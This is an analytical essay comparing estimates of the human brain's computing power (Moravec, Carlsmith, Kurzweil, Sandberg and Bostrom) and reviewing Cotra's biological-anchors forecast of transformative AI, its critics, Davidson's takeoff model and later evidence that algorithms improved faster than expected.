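Moravec's figure lies well inside the range, but the range covers 35 years of hardware progress. Most of the upper part comes from the two network models, which there are good reasons to think overstate the computation required. Without them, changing one assumption at a time gives estimates from 10^12 to 10^15, a spread of 15 years. Correcting only the size of the retina would lower Moravec's estimate about tenfold, which would have made his forecast more optimistic.

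### Image classifiers and the visual cortex

Carlsmith also applied the functional method to the visual cortex, using networks that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. EfficientNet-B2 includes the right label among its five best guesses about 95% of the time, which is roughly what a person achieves, at a cost of 10^9 FLOP per image. People recognise about ten images a second, so the matching rate is 10^10 FLOP/s. The estimate for the whole brain is then

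10^10 × *k* / *f*

where *f* is the fraction of the brain's capacity that does this job, and *k* is the extra computation a network would need to classify images fully as well as a person.

Recordings of neurons give the comparison some support. Cadena and colleagues found in 2019 that features from a trained image classifier accounted for about half of the explainable variation in the responses of neurons in a monkey's primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process images. Some units in the early layers of such networks respond to edges at particular angles, as neurons in that area do.

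Neither *f* nor *k* is known. Carlsmith estimated that the visual cortex contains 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, then guessed how much of it is used for classification.

| Assumed share doing the job | *k* | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the visual cortex | 10 | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| 1% of the visual cortex | 100 | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| 1% of the primary visual cortex | 1,000 | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

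Carlsmith had some basis for the smaller values of *k*, but he admits that he made up the last factor of ten. A tenfold increase in computation would let the network take in about as many values as the optic nerve has fibres. A larger network that performs better on ordinary photographs unlike those it was trained on needs roughly a hundred times the computation.

The fraction *f* may not be well defined, because the visual cortex may have no separate part that classifies images. In mice, the same neurons in the primary visual cortex respond both to what the animal sees and to how it moves. Carlsmith compares his question to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" The estimate also depends on the choice of task, because a network that locates every object in the picture as well needs about 300 times as much computation as one that only names the main object.

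Other researchers have applied the method to hearing and language. Eric Drexler got 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain from a speech recogniser and 10^13 from a translation system, while Ray Kurzweil got 10^14 from a program that locates sounds. Each estimate depends on a guess that the task uses 0.1% or 1% of the brain.

Carlsmith gave all these results less weight than his estimates from neurons and their connections, which ran from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He took the visual-cortex figures as weak evidence that this range was not much too low. The evidence may be even weaker than he thought, because he chose *k* and *f* himself, and equally defensible guesses could have changed the answer by a factor of a thousand.

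### A ladder of animal brains

Moravec used his conversion to rank animals and machines on one scale, and he expected robots to move up it in roughly the order that animals evolved.

| Animal | MIPS | Machine that Moravec compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Housefly | 100 | Navlab, Carnegie Mellon's self-steering vehicle |
| Guppy | 1,000 | A robot that maps and navigates unfamiliar buildings |
| Lizard | 10,000 | A home robot that runs programs for simple chores |
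| Human | 100 million | Home computers shortly before 2030 |

The fly's 100 MIPS is based on 100,000 neurons at 1,000 instructions a second each. At the retina's rate of 10 instructions a second per neuron, the fly would need only 1 MIPS. Moravec elsewhere calls 1 MIPS "insect brainpower", so his two figures for insects differ by a factor of 100, as do the estimates for people based on volume and on neurons.

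The ladder ranks computers by computing power and does not show what they can do. Navlab could follow a road, unlike a fly, but it could not take flight, find food or dodge a hand. Even if a 100-MIPS computer is powerful enough for all of a fly's behaviour, someone still has to write the program, and Moravec had no example of a machine that matched an animal's whole range of behaviour.

### Checks from memory and chess

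Moravec offered two pieces of evidence that 100 million MIPS was about right. One was the ratio of memory to speed. Computers have usually had about a megabyte of memory for each MIPS, and if each of the brain's 100 trillion connections stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, which fits the same ratio. But Moravec only assumed that each connection stores one byte. He also explained the ratio in computers by what customers will tolerate, since a machine with much more memory for its speed feels slow. There is no obvious reason for brains to follow the same ratio, so the match may well be a coincidence.

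The other check was Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second with 256 special chips. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would have needed

200 million × 16,000 = 3.2 × 10^12 instructions a second

or about 3 million MIPS, to keep up. Deep Blue's general-purpose processors supplied only about 1,000 MIPS. Dividing the 3 million by his 100 million for the brain gave Moravec the efficiency of one thirtieth that he thought plausible for Kasparov.

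He had already published the retina method in his 1988 book, so he did not fit the brain estimate to this result. Still, repeating the division with other brain estimates shows that the check rules out very little.

| Estimate for the brain | Efficiency needed for Kasparov to match Deep Blue |
|---|---|
| 1 million MIPS (neurons) | 3 |
| 10 million MIPS (realistic retina) | 1/3 |
| 100 million MIPS (Moravec) | 1/30 |
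| 10^12 MIPS (salamander network) | 1/300,000 |

Only the top row of the table looks impossible, since Kasparov would have had to use three times his brain's total computing power. Even that assumes he needed to do as much computation as Deep Blue. If a better program played equally well on a tenth of the computing power, every efficiency in the table would fall tenfold without any change in Kasparov's brain.

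A very low efficiency is also conceivable. Moravec's figure for human arithmetic, under a millionth of a MIPS, is less than one part in 10^14 of his figure for the brain. Chess skill also varies enormously among people whose brains are about the same size. In Moravec's history of computer chess, the number of move sequences machines could explore grew ten-million-fold between the hopeless play of the 1950s and Deep Blue. He acknowledged that hardly anyone but Kasparov could reach an efficiency of one thirtieth. If he had compared an average player's brain with a computer that played equally well, he would have needed a far lower efficiency.

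Chess would be a stronger check on the estimate of 100 million MIPS if Moravec had found one efficiency that held for several unrelated tasks. The chess result fits that estimate, but it fits ten million or a trillion MIPS almost as well.

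## Estimates from neurons, energy and communication

Most people who estimate the brain's computing power count its parts and decide how many operations a computer needs to imitate each one, rather than starting from the retina. Carlsmith calls this the mechanistic method. He also looked for evidence in the brain's energy use and in the speed at which it moves information.

### Counting spikes at synapses

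A neuron sends signals as brief electrical pulses, called spikes, along a fibre that branches out to other neurons. The junction where a branch meets another neuron is a synapse. A spike that arrives there can release chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire, and the size of that effect is the synapse's weight. In the simplest computer model, each arriving spike adds the weight to a running total for the receiving neuron, which takes one operation. The whole brain then needs

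neurons × synapses per neuron × spikes per second × operations per arriving spike

With a value near the middle of each of Carlsmith's ranges, the result is about 10^15:

10^11 × 3,000 × 0.3 × 10 = 9 × 10^14 FLOP/s

| Input | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^11 | 10^11 | 1 |
| Synapses per neuron | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Spikes per neuron per second | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
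| Operations per arriving spike | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Whole brain, FLOP/s | 10^13 | 10^17 | 10,000 |

The number of neurons is the best known of these inputs. A 2009 study found 86 billion in adult men, give or take 8 billion. Synapses are harder to count because they are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death.

Many older estimates assumed that a neuron fires 10 or even 100 times a second. Some neurons can reach 100, but the brain does not have enough energy to sustain that as an average. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003, from the energy used by each spike, that neurons in the cortex fire about 0.16 times a second on average. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses. Electrodes often record higher rates, but they tend to pick up the most active cells. The energy argument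 is good evidence for an average of 1 or less, though it depends on Lennie's figure for the energy used by each spike.

The number of operations per arriving spike is the most uncertain input. Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 operations to model how a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and at least 10 more for learning. Carlsmith's upper value of 100 covers the 40 and leaves a margin for details he may have missed. Better microscopes and recordings could narrow the other inputs, but they would not be enough for this one, because it depends on which details of a synapse affect behaviour, and neuroscientists do not know what most circuits in the brain are for.

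One study found that a synapse's strength carries at least 4.7 bits of information. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough for the operations, which would let AI chips run them at their faster 8-bit speeds.

The formula also assumes that the computer does nothing at a synapse between spikes. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at fixed time steps. With steps of one millisecond, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 operations a second, even if each update takes only one operation. At 0.3 spikes a second, each synapse is updated more than 3,000 times for every spike that arrives, so the choice of programming method affects the estimate more than any input in the table.

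### Firing, learning and slower signals

A model of the brain must also work out when each neuron fires. There are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but the program may have to check each neuron at every tick. The cost depends on the model:

- An artificial neuron of the kind used in machine learning, checked every 10 milliseconds, needs one operation per check, or 10^13 FLOP/s for the brain.
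- Eugene Izhikevich's simplified model, which reproduces many known firing patterns, needs 13 operations per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s.
- The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, a classic description of the electric currents through a neuron's membrane, need 120 operations per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith considers the last of these more than enough, and he believes that many computational neuroscientists would agree.

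He allows up to 100 operations per arriving spike for learning. Training an artificial network in the standard way takes about as much computation again as running it, and several experts he consulted expected a similar overhead in the brain. But nobody knows what learning rule the brain uses. If ion channels (the pores that let charged particles through a neuron's membrane) also adjust with experience, as the neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested, the brain has far more to update than its synapses.

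The brain also signals through chemicals that spread through the fluid between cells, and through glia, which are non-neuronal cells that respond to nearby activity. Most of these signals are slower or less precisely aimed than spikes. A nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release one packet of a neuropeptide, a large signalling molecule. Carlsmith concluded that such signals matter to behaviour but add little to the total.

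His ranges for synapses, firing and learning are all roughly 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, but their agreement doesn't confirm them because, as he admits, he did not analyse them independently. He started from one operation per arriving spike and then checked how much a margin of 10 to 100 times would cover.

### The limit from energy

The brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information. Erasing a bit means resetting it so that nobody can recover its old value from the result. By Landauer's principle, each erasure must release at least

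*k* × *T* × ln 2 joules

of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this comes to 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain can therefore erase at most

20 / (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits a second

An ordinary operation takes two numbers and returns one of the same length, so an 8-bit operation erases at least 8 bits. A perfectly efficient computer running on the brain's power could perform about 9 × 10^20 such operations a second. Existing circuit designs erase about 512 bits in an 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the maximum to about 10^19 a second.

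Carlsmith calls this the limit method. It gives a firm upper limit on how many bits a brain can erase, but not directly on how many operations a computer needs to match the brain, because some hard computations can be done without erasing anything. For example, splitting a large number into its two prime factors loses no information, since multiplying the factors gives the number back. Yet factoring one 800-bit number took about 900 years of processor time, spread over many processors. If the brain did something similar with very few erasures, a computer might need far more than 7 × 10^21 operations a second to match it.

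The experts who dismissed this possibility argued mainly that the brain wastes too much energy. A single spike in the cortex carries very little information but releases 10 to 100 billion times *kT*, which is roughly the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who advised on the study, was confident that the brain needs at least 10 molecules of ATP, the chemical that powers cells, to do the work of one floating-point operation. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules a second, so the limit would be 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Michael Frank, who works on computers that avoid erasing bits, thought some processes in the brain might still come close to avoiding erasure.

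Carlsmith considers it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, though he notes that the arguments about waste hardly depend on Landauer's principle. He is probably right about this upper limit, but it is 70 million times Moravec's estimate and the method gives no lower limit, so it does little to narrow a forecast.

### Estimates from communication

In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) also describes, but does not examine in detail, a method based on communication, meaning how much information a system can move, how far and how fast. A computer's processors sit idle if data reach them too slowly, and faster connections help little if there are too few processors to use the data. If brains strike a similar balance, how fast they move information gives some indication of their computing power.

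Christiano roughly estimated the brain's communication capacity and found it comparable to or lower than that of the V100, an Nvidia chip that performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. By this reasoning, 10^14 FLOP/s or less would be enough to match the brain.

AI Impacts, the research group for which Grace wrote, reached a much higher figure with a supercomputer benchmark. The benchmark measures how many links a machine crosses per second as it searches a large random network of points, a rate called traversed edges per second (TEPS). AI Impacts counted each spike arriving at a synapse as one crossing and estimated the brain's rate at 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 TEPS. Eight leading supercomputers performed about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. A brain with the same ratio would perform 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

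This estimate depends on the neuron-and-synapse count. AI Impacts put the number of synapses at 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 and the firing rate at 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, and multiplying those figures gives its range in TEPS. Like Carlsmith, it counted arriving spikes, but it then multiplied by 500 to 600 operations per spike where he used 1 to 100. Its multiplier reflects how engineers balanced computation against communication in eight supercomputers, and there is no particular reason for it to hold in a brain.

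Neither version sets an upper or lower limit. Their estimates also differ by a factor of at least 100, so the method cannot yet distinguish between the low and high ends of the mechanistic range.

### Published figures

Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, extrapolated from programs that imitate parts of the brain. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region important for movement, took 10^8 calculations a second, which scales to 10^15 for 10^11 neurons. In 2005 he estimated that 10^16 calculations a second would be enough to match human intelligence, which Grace treats as roughly 10^16 FLOP/s. His estimate for simulating a particular person's personality was higher, at 10^19 calculations a second, because he allowed 1,000 calculations for each signal at a synapse.

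Bostrom used the neuron-and-synapse count in 1998, assuming 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. In 2008 he and Sandberg estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain, or copy its workings in software, at several levels of detail.

| Source | Method | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1998) | Scaling up from the retina | 10^14 |
| Bostrom (1998) | Neurons × synapses × signals × bits | 10^17 |
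| Kurzweil (2005) | Scaling up from simulated brain regions | 10^16 |
| Kurzweil (2005), one personality | Synapses × signals × 1,000 calculations | 10^19 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) | Emulating populations of neurons | 10^15 |
| | Emulating neurons and their spikes | 10^18 |
| | Emulating electrical activity inside neurons | 10^22 |
| | Emulating the cell's chemistry | 10^25 |
| | Emulating single molecules | 10^43 |
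| AI Impacts | Traversed edges per second | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Carlsmith (2020) | Neurons, synapses and spikes | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Carlsmith (2020) | Energy limit | at most about 7 × 10^21 |

Bostrom's inputs multiply to 2.5 × 10^17. Replacing his 100 signals a second with 0.1 to 1 lowers the result to between 2.5 × 10^14 and 2.5 × 10^15, near the middle of Carlsmith's range. Bostrom and Carlsmith disagree mainly about how often neurons fire, and Lennie's energy calculation supports the lower rate. Several other authors used the same formula, so their agreement adds little evidence. Carlsmith says that none of these estimates is a good guide if the basic approach is wrong.

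Sandberg and Bostrom's figures vary much more because they depend on how much detail is simulated. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, the consensus was that the right level of detail lay somewhere between spikes and cell chemistry, which differ by a factor of ten million in the computing power they require. The attendees were not a representative sample of neuroscientists. They were also asking what it takes to copy a brain rather than only match its abilities, so the emulation figures are likely too high for a forecast of machine intelligence unless the fine details turn out to be essential.

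Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, and he gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is required. He formed these personal judgements after consulting more than 30 experts, and he warns that the experts may have leaned towards low figures.

He still found the reasons for a figure below the range of 10^13 to 10^17 more persuasive than those for a figure above it. Brains seem to use many unreliable neurons to represent one quantity, which a computer can store as a single number. Recordings suggest that activity in local networks of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten dimensions.

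Applying the mechanistic method to a computer chip gives far too high a figure. A V100 has 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who did not understand the chip might count one operation per transistor per tick and estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about 200,000 times what the chip can perform. Nobody knows whether counting synapses overstates the brain's computing power in the same way, but the example shows how large such an error could be.

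### How much one neuron computes

In the simple count, a neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough. Real neurons receive most of their inputs on dendrites, branching extensions that can produce spikes of their own. Inputs on the same branch can interact, so their combined effect may differ from their sum.

Beniaguev and colleagues tested in 2020 how much computation this might add, in work that Carlsmith discusses at length. They fed random inputs to a detailed simulation of one neuron from the cortex and trained artificial networks to predict its voltage and spikes millisecond by millisecond. To do this accurately, they needed a network of seven layers, each with 128 channels. When they removed the electrical effect of NMDA receptors from the simulation, a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

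The seven-layer network performs about 10 million multiply-and-add steps for each millisecond of the neuron's activity, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Running one such network for each of 10^11 neurons would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, two million times the middle estimate of 10^15.

There are good reasons to think this figure is too high. Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network could probably do the job. In 2003, Poirazi and colleagues used a two-layer network to explain 94% of the variation in another detailed neuron model, though on a different test. Predicting every spike to the millisecond may also be unnecessary, since only the firing rate may matter in many parts of the brain.

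Predicting a system can also take more computation than anyone could use the system to perform. Carlsmith notes that forecasters may need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, but they can't use the hurricane to run their other programs. By his energy figures, if the brain performed 2 × 10^21 ordinary 8-bit operations a second, erasing the bits alone would take at least 48 watts, more than twice what the brain uses. So neurons cannot be doing the network's arithmetic in the ordinary way, although a computer might still need that much arithmetic to imitate them.

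Dario Amodei, another adviser on the study, argued that the shape of dendrites limits their extra cost. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes one operation, and each non-linear step, such as applying a threshold, takes 10. Without dendrites the model needs 1,010 operations. If it first combines the inputs on ten branches of 100 each, it needs

10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 operations

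which is only 11% more. A branching tree cannot have more branch points than inputs, so even the most elaborate tree would raise the cost only about elevenfold.

This argument works for a model that already processes every input at every tick. It is weaker for Carlsmith's estimate, which counts operations only when a spike arrives. A neuron with 1,000 inputs, each receiving one spike a second, gets about one spike per millisecond. If the model must recompute 100 branches every millisecond at 10 operations each, it uses 1,000 operations per arriving spike, ten times Carlsmith's upper value. Dendrites could therefore push the total above 10^17 even if no neuron has to be modeled with a seven-layer network.

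As a direct test, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed teaching a single living neuron a task that their network could learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that the simple count is far too low. Christiano was very sceptical that a neuron could learn such a task.

### Whether brains perform operations at all

A more basic objection is that "operations per second" may not apply to brains. Brains have no central clock, their voltages vary continuously, and they store and process information in the same place. On this view, neuroscience cannot determine how many FLOP/s a brain performs because the question itself is mistaken.

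Carlsmith largely agrees, and compares the problem to replacing a steel bridge with a brick one. Although no particular number of bricks is equivalent to the steel bridge, we can ask how many would be enough to build a bridge across the same river. Similarly, he asks how many operations would be enough to do the tasks a brain does, whether or not the brain performs any operations itself. He assumes that a computer can do those tasks in principle, which few scientists dispute.

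This answers the objection well, but it weakens the case for forecasting from brain estimates. A better design might need far less computing power, so we can't infer the minimum from an amount that is sufficient. Claim (c) relies on a date when hardware equals a brain, which may not exist. At most, a forecaster can name a level of computing power beyond which a shortage of operations no longer explains why machines fall short of people.

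Memory and communication speed can also limit a computer's performance. When Izhikevich ran a simulation of the brain, the synaptic weights would have filled 10,000 terabytes. He did not have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. A computer with 10^15 FLOP/s could spend most of its time waiting for data or repeating work if it had too little memory or too slow a connection to it.

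### Enough for the right program

Carlsmith's conclusion assumes "the right software, which may be very hard to create". The worm *C. elegans* shows how much depends on that software. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Simulating every neuron with the Hodgkin-Huxley equations would take about 3 × 10^8 FLOP/s, a tiny fraction of what one V100 can do. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Stephen Larson, who works on one such project, told him that no model captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does.

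More data might not be enough to find the program either. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Kording applied the usual methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s. They could observe and alter any part of the chip, which no one can do with a brain. The methods turned up interesting patterns in the data but did not explain how the chip processes information.

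## From running a brain to training one: the biological anchors forecast

Nobody has worked out the brain's program by studying the brain, so AI developers let computers learn programs. They start with a neural network whose parameters (adjustable numbers, loosely comparable to the weights of synapses) have random values. They feed it examples and adjust the parameters after each batch to improve its answers. This training takes far more operations than running the finished network for a second, partly because networks learn slowly. Ajeya Cotra estimated in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) that a person would take about 3,000 years to read the text used to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, had the equivalent of 400,000 years of practice, while human professionals need a few years.

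Claim (c), that machines reach human level when hardware equals a brain, leaves out the cost of training. A computer that can run a brain-sized network may exist decades before anyone can afford to train such a network. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the inclusion of training as the main difference between Cotra's forecast and the earlier ones by Moravec, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who all based theirs on the number of operations a brain performs per second.

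Cotra was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith also worked. In September 2020 she posted her *Draft report on AI timelines* on LessWrong, a discussion forum. She wanted to estimate when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that speeds up economic growth about tenfold, from roughly 3% a year to 30%. According to Epoch AI's summary, she treated computing power as the main bottleneck and estimated how many operations it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and then when somebody could afford that many.

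### The training estimate

Cotra calculated training compute with a formula based on how the data requirements of existing networks grow with their size:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × 1,700 × *P*^0.8

Here *F* is the number of operations the model performs per second of its own experience, and *P* is its number of parameters. The model needs 1,700 × *P*^0.8 data points, and *H*, the effective horizon, is the number of seconds of experience in each one. *H* is about a second if a trainer can tell from the next word whether the model did well, and much longer if the trainer has to wait for the outcome of a week's work.

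Her middle case, the "medium horizon" anchor, goes from a brain to a training run as follows:

1. A brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, the middle of Carlsmith's range.
2. Networks designed by people in 2020 are probably less efficient than brains, so the model needs ten times as much, and *F* is 10^16.
3. Existing networks suggest about 30 operations per second for each parameter, so *P* is about 3 × 10^14, a little below the number of synapses in a brain.
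4. A network of that size needs 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8, or about 6.5 × 10^14 data points.
5. Each data point takes about 32,000 seconds of experience, or nine hours.

Multiplying these gives 10^16 × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10^14, or about 2 × 10^35 FLOP. Cotra's median for this anchor is lower, at 3 × 10^34, probably because she gave most inputs a wide range rather than a single value. Even at the lower figure, training would take 95 billion years on a computer running at 10^16 FLOP/s, which is fast enough to run the finished model.

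She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. A model that answers customers' calls can learn from feedback on a few words or minutes of talk. But she thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and natural selection had tested that ability over whole generations, so *H* could be months or years. It could also be shorter, because developers can train a model to copy experts, reward sensible steps before the outcome is known, or build long chains of reasoning out of short ones. OpenAI's program for the game Dota learned to win matches of about 20 minutes with a horizon of only two minutes.

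A small model of hers illustrates how much this matters. In it, a fraction *q* of the training data goes to skills with the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder goes to skills with the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. If *q* is 0.8, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If *q* is 0.2, it is 4.4 years, and training takes about 150,000 times as much compute. Nobody knew what *q* would be for a transformative model.

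### Six anchors and their weights

Cotra could not settle such questions, so she used six biological anchors, quantities from biology that might indicate how much compute training would require, and gave each a probability.

| Anchor | Basis | Weight | Median training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Operations in one brain from birth to age 32 | 5% | 10^28 |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, about 32 seconds per data point | 20% | 10^31 |
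| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 5 years per data point | 10% | 3 × 10^33 |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, about 9 hours per data point | 30% | 3 × 10^34 |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, about a year per data point | 15% | 10^38 |
| Evolution | Operations in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% | 10^41 |
| None of these | More than evolution used | 10% | none given |

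The lifetime anchor starts from 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, which is 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, mainly because existing models needed much more experience than a person gets, and because people usually make things far less efficiently than nature grows them. She then ruled out any requirement below 10^23 FLOP, the size of AlphaStar's training run, and lowered the probability of those up to 10^27 FLOP. She reasoned that if so little computation were enough, some rich company would already have built the system. These adjustments removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10^28 FLOP.

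For the evolution anchor, she assumed the typical ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm. With 10^21 such animals alive at any time, each performing 10^4 FLOP/s, the total over 10^16 seconds is 10^41 FLOP.

The genome anchor rests on the idea that evolution searched through compact genomes rather than all possible brains. Cotra doubted this anchor because researchers had tried and failed to build models that pick up new video games as quickly as a person. If a model had to learn only as many parameters as a genome has bytes, training one to do this would have cost less than $3 million in 2020. She estimated a cost of $200 million if the network needed data for all its own parameters, which would explain why nobody had done it.

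### From operations to a year

At about 10^17 FLOP per dollar, the price Cotra used for 2020, the medium-horizon run would have cost $300 quadrillion, thousands of times the annual output of the world economy. In her model, the run eventually becomes affordable because hardware gets cheaper, better algorithms divide the number of operations needed by about 1.3 each year, and developers spend more. She assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion by 2025, and that spending would then double every 2 to 2.5 years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

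The table applies these trends to the medium-horizon anchor. For hardware, it uses Epoch AI's later estimate of 35% improvement a year, which was close to her forecast.

| Year | FLOP needed | FLOP per dollar | Cost of the run | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 8 × 10^33 | 4 × 10^17 | $18 quadrillion | $1 billion |
| 2035 | 6 × 10^32 | 9 × 10^18 | $65 trillion | $16–32 billion |
| 2045 | 4 × 10^31 | 2 × 10^20 | $230 billion | $260–440 billion |

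On these numbers, somebody can afford the training run in about 2045. Cotra's full calculation repeated this for every anchor and combined the weighted results. *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives her forecast as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### Contemporary criticism

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI and the founder of LessWrong, rejected the approach in an essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". He argued that the number of operations in a brain does not constrain the method that will eventually produce machine intelligence, because that method need not resemble a brain or the networks of 2020. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) illustrates the point with flight. Nobody could buy an aeroplane at any price in 1900, and the reason people could by 1920 was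 not that the methods of 1900 had steadily become cheaper.

Yudkowsky also argued that AI should be expected sooner. If the known methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would have decades to find better ones, and they would probably succeed. This is a good argument that the forecast is too late, although we can't derive a date from it.

Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra had not made. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended the anchors as a way of bounding the date. That is a sensible use of the upper anchors, because if training takes no more computation than evolution did, and computing keeps getting cheaper, transformative AI is unlikely to be many centuries away. But Yudkowsky's objection applies fully to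 the early end of the distribution, because a new method could make even the lowest brain-based estimate too high.

The blogger nostalgebraist thought the result depended on one assumption, that Moore's law would continue. Given enough decades of cheaper hardware, someone can afford any amount of computation, even a rerun of evolution, so the anchors hardly matter. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions and that the model was still useful because it calculated a date from them. The calculations mostly support Alexander. If budgets stayed at $1 billion and algorithms did not improve, hardware getting 35% better each year would not make the medium-horizon run affordable until around 2085. Higher spending and better algorithms bring that date forward by forty years.

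Nostalgebraist's second criticism, made almost in passing, turned out to be the more important one. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model, and she based that part mainly on a single paper about image classifiers. Nostalgebraist did not mind the admission but thought she had put her effort into the wrong parts.

Others found the anchors themselves arbitrary. The number of nematodes that have ever lived, for example, has no obvious bearing on training a neural network. Alexander replies that the very high and very low anchors cancel out, and that using only a human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the answer. The calculation above gives 2045 for roughly that case and 2052 for the whole model, a modest but not negligible difference. Whether the anchors cancel out also depends on their weights, which Cotra chose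 by judgement.

In *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, the economist David Roodman discusses how to combine the anchors. He notes that the standard way to combine two uncertain estimates of the same quantity is to average them, giving more weight to the more precise one. This produces a narrower range than either estimate alone. Cotra instead treated the anchors as rival theories, at most one of which is right, so her range stayed as wide as the disagreement between them. Her choice seems better, since the lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of 10^13 and so can't both be estimates of the same quantity.

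David Schneider-Joseph, quoted in Alexander's *Open Thread 422* (2026), later objected to Cotra's use of 2020 as the baseline year. To compare artificial networks with brains, Cotra looked at how other inventions compare with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of her examples had nothing to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so it is unclear which year to start counting algorithmic progress from. If algorithms improve 30% a year, starting five years too late changes the requirement by a factor of less than four. If they improve threefold a year, it changes the requirement by a factor of 243.

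### Davidson's extension

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a model that kept Cotra's approach to the training requirement but added a feedback loop. In his model, AI systems that can do some AI research help improve chips and algorithms faster, which leads to better AI systems. He measured progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress, and tied each level to a share of the economy's tasks that AI could perform.

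Davidson's central estimate was that going from 1% of tasks to 20% would take 100 times as much effective compute, and going from 20% to all of them would take a further 10,000 times as much. He based this partly on how animals' behaviour changes with brain size. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, another of Alexander's reviews, reports that going from 20% to all tasks would take about three years. According to Alexander, the feedback moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

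One reviewer thought this was still too early. *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives five independent arguments for a later date. So informed people who examined the model could disagree about which way to correct it.

### Growth faster than the forecast

By 2026 Alexander thought a date in the 2050s was no longer plausible, although most of Cotra's assumptions had held up. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* he attributes the error to effective compute, which grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold that Cotra and Davidson had expected. He writes that they were close on spending and hardware prices, but expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year when the measured rate was 200%, or threefold.

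His figures come from a report card on Davidson's model, John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), but the two do not quite agree.

| | Alexander | Crox |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly growth in effective compute | 3.6-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Measured yearly growth | 10.7-fold | about 12-fold |
| Part due to more computing | 3.6-fold | 4- to 5-fold |
| Part due to better algorithms | 3-fold | about 3-fold |
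| Share of the error due to algorithms | about three quarters | about half |

The last row compares the threefold improvement with the expected 30%, on a logarithmic scale. Alexander gives 3.6 as both the forecasters' expected total growth and the measured growth in computing alone, so one of the two may be a mistake. By Crox's figures, Davidson expected training compute to grow about 1.9-fold a year, and underestimating that growth contributed nearly as much to the forecast's error as underestimating algorithmic progress. Alexander's explanation therefore fits Cotra's model better than it fits Davidson's.

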